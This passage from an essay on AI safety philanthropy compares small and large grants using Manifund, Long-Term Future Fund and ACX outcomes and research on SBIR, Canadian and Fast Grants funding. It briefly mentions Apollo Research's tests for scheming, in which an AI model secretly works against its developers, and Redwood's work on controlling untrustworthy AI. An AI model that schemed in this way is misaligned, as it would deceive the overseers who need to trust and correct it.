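| Firm money only, with dilution | 18x | $2.6M |

With Manifund's 20 percent, either correction brings the stake below $5.2 million, though only just in the case of the firm money.

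Manifund picked Timaeus after seeing how well it had done, and thinks it could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. The return could still be real, and one very large success can justify a whole portfolio, but it is weak evidence of what the next $143,000 will achieve. If every other regrant had been worthless, the programme would have returned about 1.5 times its budget on Manifund's figures, and half its budget on those in the last row.

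The calculation is also poor evidence for donating fast, although Manifund uses it that way. It counts all the money from 2023 as one round, so SFF's grant a few months later earned the same 53x, and its stake would be worth $24 million. The calculated return is higher for giving in 2023 than in 2025, when Coefficient's $3.5 million would have returned at most nine times its value.

Richardson, writing for Manifund before the merger, thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, told him that the regrants let the team start months earlier, and that he was pretty sure making them public had helped Timaeus raise money from SFF and other funders. If, for example, there was a 10 percent chance that Timaeus would never have started without the regrants, they account for $3.2 million of the $32 million, or $22 for every dollar regranted.

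But Coefficient would have spent that $3.2 million on something else. If Resolution is 10 percent better than Coefficient's next-best use of the money, the regrants gained $320,000, or a little over $2 per dollar granted. That would still be a good grant. Both percentages are invented, but any estimate of counterfactual impact needs numbers like them, and they can easily lower the estimate from $53 per dollar to about $2.

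The $160 million combines one foundation's forecast of what Resolution will achieve with an estimate of its costs. Coefficient was the only funder at the start. If Resolution could do the same research for half the money, the "return" on Timaeus would be half as large, even though the research would be better value.

Timaeus's output is easier to defend. Richardson said that Timaeus and its collaborators had published numerous papers, and that it had given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He thought it had shown that its line of research was worth pursuing, which was the purpose of the original grant. It is still unclear whether the research makes AI safer. When Resolution launched, its founders wrote that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the largest models.

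### The rest of Manifund's list

Manifund asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank all its regrants in hindsight, and published the top five and the eighth as its best successes. These six grants received about $741,000, or 14 percent of the regranting budget. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of a programme when giving is hits-based. That is true if the other grants did no harm and somebody can put a value on the successes, but valuing them is hard.

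The smallest grant, $2,500 to Neuronpedia in July 2023, has some of the best evidence of results. It was the project's first funding, when it was still a game. Neuronpedia became an open platform for studying the insides of AI models, and researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use it. Joseph Bloom, who had been working independently for six months, received $25,000 for another six. He released SAE Lens, an open software library for the same kind of research, and later became the model transparency lead at UK AISI. The two projects later collaborated. Other people's use of these tools is a real outcome, so it is much better evidence than the money Neuronpedia later received from four other funders. Those funders also deserve some of the credit for what Neuronpedia became.

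Dan Hendrycks's $190,000 grant for questions about hazardous knowledge funded the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. A PhD student and an undergraduate ran the project, and paid consultants did most of the work. Manifund calls WMDP the standard test in research on "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. But $190,000 is more than most small funds would give, and a large funder might well have paid for the project.

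Apollo Research is weaker evidence for small grants. Three regrantors gave it $335,000 in late 2023, after it had raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. It has since grown from eight people to about forty and built early tests for scheming, in which an AI model secretly works against its developers. Manifund admits that this grant is less exciting than the others because it came later. Manifund's estimate of a tenfold return depends on its own guess that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026.

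The two remaining successes are Rob Long and the newsletter ChinaTalk. Long's five weeks of research cost $7,200. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. ChinaTalk had a budget of $35,000 a year before two regrantors gave it a similar sum. It now has five full-time staff, and it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media did.

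Richardson looked for regrants to early projects that needed money quickly, that Open Philanthropy might miss, and that drew on a regrantor's own expertise. He reviewed both successes and regrants that he thought fitted these criteria less well. Even a grant he liked had weak points. Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to update his survey of AI safety research. Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd gave $9,000, and Open Philanthropy and other donors then added $17,000. The new survey got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the first one, and the polished version for policymakers never appeared, so the spare money went towards the next edition. Nanda was less sure than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant.

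### What happened to whole batches of grants

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) is the nearest thing to an independent audit. Sempere reviewed two rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants at least two years after they were made. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 by whether they had met expectations.

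| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41 percent of the money. If all six grants with unknown outcomes also succeeded, the share of successful grants would be 74 percent. Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40 percent. He found it a little disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

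He assessed the grants quickly, searching Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and consulting few people. At first he took finding nothing as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grantees, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. So the unknown grants probably include some successes. The ratings are also his own judgements and depend on what he expected, so a modest project that went to plan would rank above an ambitious one that fell short but did more good.

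The grants Sempere rated above expectations included $39,000 for Robert Miles's videos on AI safety. Average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, and he estimated that the grant came to roughly 7 cents per view. He noted that Miles had other income, and that nobody knew whether the viewers became researchers or donors. A $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow did as well as expected, keeping the centre open until it became self-supporting in 2020.

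Grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better. Sempere took this to suggest a model in which people first prove their ability through unpaid work and get funding later. This would make a fund's record look better but exclude people who can't afford to work for free.

Sempere kept his assessments of most individual grantees private, because a harsh and possibly mistaken review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He showed them to some of the fund's managers, and several found them at least somewhat useful. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done something similar.

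In the fund's own report on late 2021, Bergal and colleagues mostly explain why they made each grant, and they published it too early to know what many of the grantees would achieve. Giving What We Can, an outside organisation, evaluated the fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its own recommendations. That decision reflects well on the fund as a grantmaker, but it doesn't show what share of the grants succeeded.

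Surveys of grantees could provide some of the missing evidence, especially if they covered what people would have done without the money. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a survey that compares small grants with large ones.

### Astral Codex Ten's follow-ups

Scott Alexander has followed up his grants more openly than most funders. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reviews 73 grants from two rounds, three years after the first and one year after the second. The grants totaled about $3 million. Only some concerned AI, but their average of $41,000 was almost the same as the Long-Term Future Fund's, and the kinds of applicants were similar.

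He lists 17 of the 73 grantees as sending no update this time. Thirteen of them were among the 40 in the older round, so the response rate was 88 percent after one year and 68 percent after three. Some of his emails had gone to spam, and he could often find out what had happened from a public website. He could find nothing about two of the grantees, and two others had returned the money.

For the grants connected with AI safety, much of the outcome is what the person did next.

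| What the grant was for | What followed |
|---|---|
| Help with interviewing for a professorship | The grantee got the job and leads AI safety research at a university |
| A first step into AI safety research | The grantee runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires |
| Lobbying on AI and biosecurity in Australia | It grew into Good Ancestors, the only nonprofit to give oral evidence to a Senate inquiry on AI |
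| A political campaign | The candidate lost and now works at an AI policy think tank |
| Software for checking drug trial designs | The team switched to AI safety, and two members worked on research at Anthropic |
| A workshop on AI safety theory | The workshop took place and produced a write-up |
| Apart Research, which trains AI safety researchers | No update, and it seemed to need money urgently |

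These results are encouraging for the price, though people ambitious enough to apply might have entered the field anyway. Alexander thought that Good Ancestors alone made up for much of the cost of all his grants, but he was wary of his own enthusiasm for lobbyists, who are good at sounding successful. He gave Good Ancestors another $65,000 in Astral Codex Ten's 2025 round.

Alexander also used a venture capital approach to check whether the whole programme had been worth $3 million. He valued the startups that came out of it at about $50 million. An investor at that stage might own 5 percent of them, worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants went to would-be startups, so if the other four-fifths did equally well as charity, they were worth $10 million. He called this a sanity check and not a real number, since much of the value came from one company, Manifold, to which he had given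 $20,000. He leaned towards running another round, but didn't think the results made it obvious that he should.

Alexander was disappointed to find that people with conventional credentials usually did better than small, scrappy startups. He also found that grantees who wrote well and answered quickly tended to succeed, and that his early doubts about how a project would produce benefits were nearly always right. Together with Sempere's finding about experience, this is a problem for anyone who funds unknown people. The applicants most likely to succeed are also the easiest for other funders to spot, so a small grant may make less difference to them. Alexander considered this problem in the case of Innovate Animal Ag, whose founder had worked at Google and which already had money from Open Philanthropy. It did excellent work and still seemed to need his grant, so strong credentials don't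 always mean that someone else will pay.

### What only a large grant can buy

No number of $40,000 grants would have created Resolution, which plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It pays much more than nonprofits and universities usually do, and it wants a lot of computing power so that AI models can do part of the research. It also expects AI companies to hold back some of their best models for long periods and share them only with outsiders who can keep them secure. A single researcher could hardly pay for that kind of security, but a large organisation can spread the cost over many projects.

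Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and another $352 million in August 2026 alone. It is giving Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, more than $70 million over two years, twice what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million from Coefficient over three years and roughly tripling its capacity. Other organisations have several large funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the funders that committed money to FAR.AI in 2025.

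Multi-year funding lets an organisation offer permanent jobs, which matters to an experienced researcher with a family. Successive six-month grants can pay the same salary, but the researcher has to keep applying and may leave if one application takes too long.

Large grants can be fast too. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Resolution's $160 million took six weeks, about as long as an applicant to the Transformative AI Fund might wait for $40,000. Coefficient now typically needs active approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator. Coefficient chose to publicise these cases, and the times are counted from the first conversation, which most applicants never get. But the cases show that speed depends at least as much on how a funder works as on the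 size of the grant.

Results per dollar are even harder to judge for large grants than for small ones. Most of Coefficient's largest grants are too recent to have produced many results, and its published evidence consists mainly of examples it is proud of. One strong example, Redwood's work on AI control, came before the $70 million. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* thought that Coefficient's grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight. Unlike most failed small grants, which are forgotten, a failed large grant can push a whole industry in the wrong direction.

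### How grantees get from one to the other

Timaeus received grants from a series of funders, each giving several times more than the one before. Explaining a grant publicly helps a project attract larger funders, as it seems to have done for Timaeus. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* also credits a forum post with bringing Leech's survey to Coefficient's attention. A small grant may therefore be worth more when a respected person explains it in public, because a larger funder can then do less investigation of its own.

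The gap between small and large grants is still wide. Manifund's grants averaged about $26,000 in 2025 and Coefficient's averaged $1.8 million, according to Manifund figures that are partly best guesses. SFF's average is near $400,000. For a group that needs more than $26,000 but isn't ready for $1.8 million, good options are to try SFF or Lightcone Commons, or to combine several smaller grants.

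Larger funders might also repay smaller ones. A reader of Manifund's post suggested that if a small fund gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of that should go back to the small fund. The small fund would want to back projects that Coefficient is likely to support, instead of avoiding them. Speculation Grants work similarly, but only within SFF's own rounds. The idea makes sense if small funders are faster and use money better. But small funders, like SFF's Speculators, would then have a reason to guess what someone else likes.

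Some organisations start without small grants. Coefficient looks for important work that nobody is doing, recruits a founder and funds the new organisation from the start. Nearly half of Resolution's founders came from a government institute. So small grants are one source of large organisations, and probably a cheap one, but nobody has counted how many large grantees started with one.

Large grants can also make it harder for new groups to form. Resolution's founders warn that their hiring of experienced researchers may have this effect, and they don't plan to take on people who still need much mentoring. Resolution will pass on part of its grant as smaller grants to other alignment researchers, which may offset some of this.

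### Whether organisations, hours or judgement are scarce

In 2026 funders disagreed about what would stop the field from using more money well. Nan Ransohoff's forecast of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in new giving underlies the argument. Even the low end is 37 times what Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026. However, the forecast is of intended giving, and not all of the money would go to AI safety.

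EA Funds expects a shortage of organisations. It sees many programmes that train people but few that help them start organisations, and it thinks more people would try if they could get early money without months of uncertain fundraising. The founders of Resolution partly agree, but say that new teams lack experienced researchers and that a $25,000 grant can't produce them quickly.

Coefficient says in its recruiting post that a shortage of grantmakers delays its funding. It expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says that with one fewer hire, that money usually sits in an account for another year. FAR AI has had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its page *Grantmaking* describes a $12 million programme that considered only researchers nominated by experts, because it lacked the capacity to evaluate others.

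Alexander found Coefficient's argument confusing. He named five organisations, including Apollo and METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million. SFF hires people like him for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

A Coefficient grantmaker replied that an organisation may want money from other funders, may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or may be waiting for someone to have time to investigate. Extra spending there might also do some good but fall below Coefficient's bar. The new staff would spend much of their time deciding which organisations should exist and finding people to run them, which takes far longer than answering applications. The two positions therefore seem quite compatible, because Coefficient's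 staff are short of time largely because there are too few organisations and they have to help create more.

Parikh, the former head of the Long-Term Future Fund, thinks judgement matters more than hours. Alexander's experience partly supports this, since his early doubts were usually right and he sometimes ignored them. More hours would have helped him little if he already had the right answer. But Sempere's review, done quickly by one person, still taught the fund's managers something about their own grants, so spending a few more hours on old grants might improve judgement on new ones.

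The fund's old applications would allow a better test of evaluators' judgement. Evaluators could score a sample of them without knowing which had been funded, and someone could then find out what all those applicants had done since. Comparing the scores with the outcomes would show whose judgement was worth paying for. The rejected applicants would also provide the first real estimate of what people do without a grant.

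## Evidence on grant size and speed from science and innovation funding

From 1995, the US Department of Energy kept its rankings of small companies that had applied for research grants, including those it turned down. An economist later traced what happened to both the funded and the rejected companies. Similar records for AI safety grants would settle many arguments about them.

The grants belong to the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which 11 US agencies gave small companies about $2.5 billion in 2017. In 2013, a Phase 1 grant paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible. Winners could then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million over two years. The government takes no shares in return.

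### Comparing companies on either side of a cut-off

Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs*, concentrated on companies that only just won or only just lost a grant. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would be misleading, because good companies are more likely to win and would probably have done better even without the grant.

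Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, about 11 on average, and a separate office then decided how many grants to make, usually one or two. If it made two, the second-ranked company got $150,000 and the third got nothing, even though they were probably about equally good. If the companies just above the cutoff do much better than those just below it across hundreds of competitions, the grant is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because they are testing for a sudden jump in results at the cutoff, where the applicants hardly differ.

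Officials didn't know where the line would be when they ranked the companies, so they couldn't push a favourite over it, which would have invalidated the design. Howell also found no jump at the line in the companies' ages, earlier patents or locations. A typical competition had only 11 applicants, so companies ranked next to each other could still differ in quality. She therefore checked that her results held separately in competitions with few awards and in those with many.

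Her data covered more than 4,500 companies that applied to two of the department's offices between 1995 and 2013. She counted their patents and weighted them by how often they were later cited. Companies that narrowly won a Phase 1 grant ended up with about 2.5 times as many citation-weighted patents as companies that narrowly lost. In her summary, she describes this as an increase of about 250 percent, but 2.5 times as many is an increase of 150 percent.

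The increase is only about 30 percent in another of her statistical models, which gives less weight to extreme cases. At least half of the applicants had no patents afterwards and a few had a great many, so the estimate depends heavily on how the model treats those few. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the grants helped than there is for any particular size of effect.

In census data on about 2,100 of the companies, a Phase 1 grant also led to about 19 percent more employees and 15 percent more revenue. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier draft of the research, found that a grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent.

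The youngest companies gained most. Over the next three years, winners no more than two years old produced 12 times as many patents as comparable losers, while companies more than ten years old showed no clear gain. The benefit also fell by about 20 percent for each grant a company had already won from the department. Companies with several grants from other agencies also seemed to gain little, though Howell is less certain of this. Yet earlier grants from other agencies were the best predictor of a high rank, so officials tended to favour companies that probably needed the money least.

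Apart from determining who won, a company's rank barely predicted how many patents it would produce. This suggests that a fund gains little from spending weeks ranking screened applicants exactly, and it makes a lottery among them look more reasonable. The result isn't evidence against screening itself, because the officials had already removed applicants they thought unfundable.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) concludes that the effect probably isn't explained by investors treating a government grant as a sign of quality. Santoleri and colleagues tested this more directly using a European grant programme for small companies, in which some applicants received an official "quality stamp" but no money. Those companies did no better afterwards. A regrantor's public praise may still help an AI safety project raise money, since there are few large funders and they often know the regrantor,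 but the European result is a reason not to count on it.

How a funder invites ideas can also matter. The US Air Force ran two kinds of small-business competition at the same time, one with tightly specified topics and one that let companies propose their own. *Opening Up Military Innovation*, by Howell, Rathje and colleagues, compared companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost in each kind and found that the open competitions led to more adoption of new technology. This is mildly encouraging for funds that accept any idea, though the Air Force could buy the technology it liked and an AI safety fund usually can't.

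### Why the second grant did less

The larger Phase 2 grants roughly doubled a company's citation-weighted patents, but had no statistically significant effect on employees, revenue or wages. Howell concludes that Phase 1 produced far more patenting per dollar. She estimates that a Phase 1 grant yields about 1.4 citation-weighted patents and a Phase 2 grant at most 2, but those numbers seem to be ratios of winners' patents to losers', not counts of patents. The table redoes the comparison, assuming that without the grant a company would have achieved its group's average.

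| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum grant in 2013 | $150,000 | $1 million |
| Average citation-weighted patents | 12 | 20 |
| Winners compared with losers | 2.5 times as many | Twice as many |
| Approximate gain from a grant | 18 | 20 |
| Gain per $100,000 | 12 | 2 |

The estimated gains are very rough, but the difference between the phases is large. It remains large under a less favourable estimate, from a model that includes both phases together and gives a ratio of 1.4 for each. With that ratio, Phase 1 produces about 3.2 per $100,000 and Phase 2 about 0.8.

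The department made 257 Phase 1 grants in 2012, at a cost of $38 million, while its 111 Phase 2 grants that year cost $112 million. If it had spent the Phase 2 money on Phase 1 grants instead, it could have supported about 750 more companies. Howell doesn't recommend this, partly because many companies apply for Phase 1 in the hope of getting Phase 2. Phase 2 also pays for later work, such as demonstrations, which may produce fewer patents even when it goes well.

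The evidence on Phase 2 is weaker because its competitions had too few applicants for the cut-off method, so Howell simply compared winners with losers. If the department chose the better companies, this comparison should overstate the grants' effect, which makes the poor result more striking.

But many of the most promising companies never applied for Phase 2. About 37 percent of Phase 1 winners didn't apply, and the share was 55 percent among winners that had raised venture capital within two years. Some had sold too much of the company to remain eligible, and others decided that the paperwork was no longer worth it. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which Howell summarises her own research, calls this adverse selection, because Phase 2 money went disproportionately to companies that private investors had passed over.

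The study therefore compares a first grant with a second one, not a small grant with a large one. It can't show what would have happened if the department had given a promising two-year-old company $1 million at the start, or whether $40,000 would have worked as well as $150,000. For AI safety, it mostly supports giving people a first grant, especially if nobody else has funded them.

### One large grant or two small ones

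Canadian professors provide a more direct comparison of sizes. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 researchers in biology, chemistry and ecology who received grants from the country's science council in 2002. They compared four years of funding with the papers each researcher published, how often others cited them, and how many became highly cited. They assumed that output follows

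*I* = *a* × *F*ᵇ

where *I* is the researcher's impact, *F* is the funding, and *a* and *b* are constants that they estimated from the data. If *b* is 1, doubling the money doubles the output, and a funder gets the same total from one large grant or two half the size. If *b* is below 1, two smaller grants produce more. Above 1, the large grant wins, for instance because a bigger team works better together. The percentages in the table follow from the formula.

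| | Biology | Chemistry | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* for papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Papers from two half-size grants, compared with one | 52% more | 12% more | 53% more |
| *b* for citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations from two half-size grants, compared with one | 18% more | 9% fewer | 21% more |

The citation figures are uncertain, since none of the three values of *b* is statistically distinguishable from 1. Differences in funding also seemed to matter little below about $16,000 to $25,000 a year. When Fortin and Currie left out the smallest grants in biology and chemistry, *b* for papers rose to about 1, which means that splitting a large grant would not increase the number of papers.

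They found that a researcher with twice the average grant could expect their best paper to get 58 percent more citations than the best paper of a researcher with an average grant. But two researchers with average grants have two chances of a great success, and luck and talent vary much more than funding does. As a result, the well-funded researcher's best paper had 14 percent fewer citations on average than the better of the other two researchers' best papers. This gives some empirical support to the reasoning behind hits-based giving.

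None of this evidence came from an experiment, and larger grants may have gone to better researchers. That bias should make large grants look more productive than they were, so correcting for it would strengthen the case for small ones. Fortin and Currie also found that researchers whose grants grew between the two four-year periods didn't predictably become more productive.

A bigger problem is that the researchers' other sources of money were only partly known. Other funding seems to matter even if everyone had the same amount, though Fortin and Currie argue that it would matter only if people with small council grants tended to have more of it. If everyone in the study also had $30,000 from other sources, doubling a $30,000 council grant would raise a researcher's total from $60,000 to $90,000, an increase of only 50 percent. If papers rose by 32 percent, as a *b* of 0.40 implies, the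 true *b* for total funding would be about 0.68, so small grants would still do better, but by less.

Other studies mostly agree that returns diminish. In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) selected 92 papers from 3,567 search results. Twenty-four of the papers compared grant size with research performance, and most of those found that beyond some point, more money per researcher or group added little or was less productive per dollar. That point varies by field and country.

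The 92 papers also lean strongly towards spreading money out, but that is weaker evidence because 28 of them are short opinion pieces, comments or blog posts. About half of the papers cover medicine, and more than half concern the US or Canada. Researchers who dislike large centres may also be more likely to write about them. The 24 studies of performance are much stronger evidence than the opinions, though in most research of this kind, the effect of money is hard to separate from the choice of who gets it.

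The case for concentrating funding is strongest when a project has a minimum size. The usual examples are telescopes, particle accelerators and large databases. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that small groups may not have enough people for their interactions to produce something new. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that earlier studies suggest a research group needs about five to eight people, and that there is no conclusive evidence that further growth makes it more productive. That would justify funding a small team instead of eight isolated individuals. It is a weaker argument for funding an organisation of 80, which needs another reason, such as expensive computing or security.

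### Fast Grants and the value of a quick answer

In March 2020, Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen worried that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was too slow to fund research on Covid-19. They came up with Fast Grants in a five-minute call (Fortune, 2023). The program opened about ten days later.

Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reports that scientists could apply to Fast Grants for $10,000 to $500,000, and reviewers would decide within 48 hours. The work had to have a chance of helping with the pandemic within six months, and grantees had to share their results as preprints, which are drafts made public before peer review. Otherwise they could spend the money as they liked.

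The founders of Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications at most and got 4,000 within a week, according to RealKM (2021). During 2020 they raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants, which would average about $190,000 per grant if they gave out all the money. In a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, the founders say they were surprised that several people gave at least $1 million each without speaking to them. Relatively few organisations contributed.

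A 48-hour decision was possible partly because universities had already done much of the checking. Only established scientists who led their own research and were already working on Covid-19 could apply. They had laboratories, salaries and published records, and their universities could receive the money. By contrast, a successful NIH proposal typically goes through three phases of review by 10 to 20 scientists and officials.

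The founders later surveyed recipients, and Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) quotes the results. Thirty-two percent said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64 percent said the work wouldn't have happened without it. The grants also funded SalivaDirect, a Yale spit test for Covid-19 whose developers couldn't get money from their own school in time.

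These are the recipients' own guesses, given to the people who had just funded them. A scientist may sincerely but wrongly believe that nobody else would have funded the work, or another laboratory might have done the same work a month later. Only 81 recipients, fewer than a third of those with grants, answered a survey question about how they would use unrestricted funding. If about as many answered the other questions, the most satisfied may be overrepresented. A comparison with rejected applicants, like Howell's, would be far more informative, and the thousands of rejected applicants should include enough who narrowly missed funding.

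The survey also doesn't separate the effect of speed from the effect of the money. A slower grant of the same size might have let some of the 64 percent do their work. How much the programme achieved depends on how many recipients were right about needing the money and on how quickly the work would have lost its value. The table assumes that "a few months" means three, and that recipients who were wrong would have done the work three months later.

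| How many of the 64% were right | Value added if work loses 1% a month | Value added if work loses 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 65% | 74% |
| Half of them | 34% | 51% |
| None of them | 3% | 29% |

If all the recipients were right, most of the benefit came from creating work that wouldn't otherwise exist, and urgency made little difference. If none were right, the only benefit was speed, which mattered only because delay did so much harm in a pandemic. The survey can't show which case is closer to the truth. The founders thought it might take years to see which grants were most important.

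### The case for long, patient support

The best-known evidence for the opposite approach comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder. It supports biomedical scientists for years at a time, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. Standard NIH grants pay for a defined project, and a scientist whose early results are poor may find it hard to get another grant.

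Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared HHMI and NIH funding in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). Because HHMI chooses scientists who are already very successful, the study used a comparison group of NIH-funded scientists with similarly impressive early careers. It gave more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI scientists and tracked how each group's output changed over time. After their appointments, the HHMI scientists produced far more highly cited papers than the comparison group. They also explored new topics more often, and more of their papers flopped, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

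This is good evidence that the whole package works for exceptional scientists, but it is weaker than a cut-off comparison because HHMI's experts may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in anyone's publication record. HHMI scientists also got the money, the long support and the tolerance of failure together, so this comparison can't show which of them made the difference. The paper emphasises the freedom to fail early, which fits the combination of more successes and more flops, but extra money could also pay for more gambles.

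A survey of US professors did separate size from length, by asking how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their research. Only tenured professors were more willing to take risks when the grant was longer. Professors said they would mostly use larger grants to expand existing projects, while smaller grants would lead them to start new ones. People may not behave as they predict, but the answers make it less likely that longer grants alone would reproduce HHMI's results.

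A single small grant can leave room for failure. If the researcher gets $40,000 for her library and it comes to nothing, nobody asks for the money back. But if her rent depends on another grant six months later, she needs something to show by then and may avoid ideas that could take a year. A series of six-month grants therefore resembles the NIH system more than HHMI's, even if each grant arrives quickly. A fund that wants people to take risks could give an unusually good grantee two years of money, or promise early on that a well-run project that fails won't count against the next application.

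### What carries over to AI safety

Young companies applying for their first grant are the closest match to newcomers in AI safety, and they had the largest gains in any of these studies. But the companies in the census data had about 33 employees on average when they applied, and a typical founder was 51. Applying could take one or two employees two months of full-time work, which would have kept out most of the people who now fill in a 15-minute form. A graduate working alone is much less established, so she may gain more from a grant or be less likely to finish anything, and we can't tell which from these studies.

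The Canadian professors received grants closer in size to those in AI safety, but their universities paid their salaries. An extra $20,000 might buy a professor some equipment, while it might determine whether an independent researcher can work at all. Diminishing returns therefore probably begin at a larger amount for someone who lives on the grant. A salaried programmer who needs $600 of computing is more like the professors, and BlueDot looks for such applicants by asking for concrete work in progress and a specific cost that is holding it up. Fast Grants had a similar rule that applicants must already be working on the problem. Requiring work in progress makes a quick decision safer.

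An open library is useful because anyone can use it, so patents, which let their owners exclude others, are a poor measure of its value. Citations are also a poor measure, because a paper on AI safety can collect many of them without making any AI system safer. Company growth is even less relevant, since the library wouldn't be a success just because its author hired more staff. Cohen (2026) does report that the projects funded by the energy grants can stimulate complementary innovation by other firms, which is some evidence that the benefits of those grants spread.

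None of the studies accounts for harm caused by funded projects, either. This matters little when a solar panel fails, but some AI safety projects could do damage. The finding that close rankings were uninformative therefore doesn't justify skipping a safety check, because an official who can't tell the fourth-best energy company from the fifth may still recognise a proposal that nobody should fund.

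The energy companies in Howell's study could turn to hundreds of private investors, and a small grant nearly doubled their chance of getting venture capital. In AI safety, one foundation provides most of the money, so if a first grant helps one group win $1 million from that foundation, another group may get $1 million less. A comparison of winners and losers would then count the gain twice, because the winner's funding rose and the loser's fell. Anyone who repeats Howell's study with AI safety grants should therefore measure the work people produce as well as the money they raise. If many new donors arrive, this problem will shrink, and small first grants will probably become more valuable because more of the successful grantees will be able to find funding for the next stage.

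The case for speed is the hardest to transfer to AI safety. In 2020 it was clear that a three-month delay in testing would cause more deaths. AI also moves quickly, and a test of this year's models may be nearly useless next year, so the right-hand column of the table could apply to some evaluations and software tools. Slower theoretical work may belong in the left-hand column. An applicant with an expiring job offer needs a decision before her deadline, whether or not a delay would make the research less valuable.

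Grantees also need to know when they will be paid. One applicant to Lightspeed Grants received an answer within a week but was still waiting for payment two months later, and thought reliability mattered more than speed. Someone who knows she will be paid on 1 March can arrange a loan or stay in her job until then, but if she gets a fast approval with no payment date, she may resign too early.
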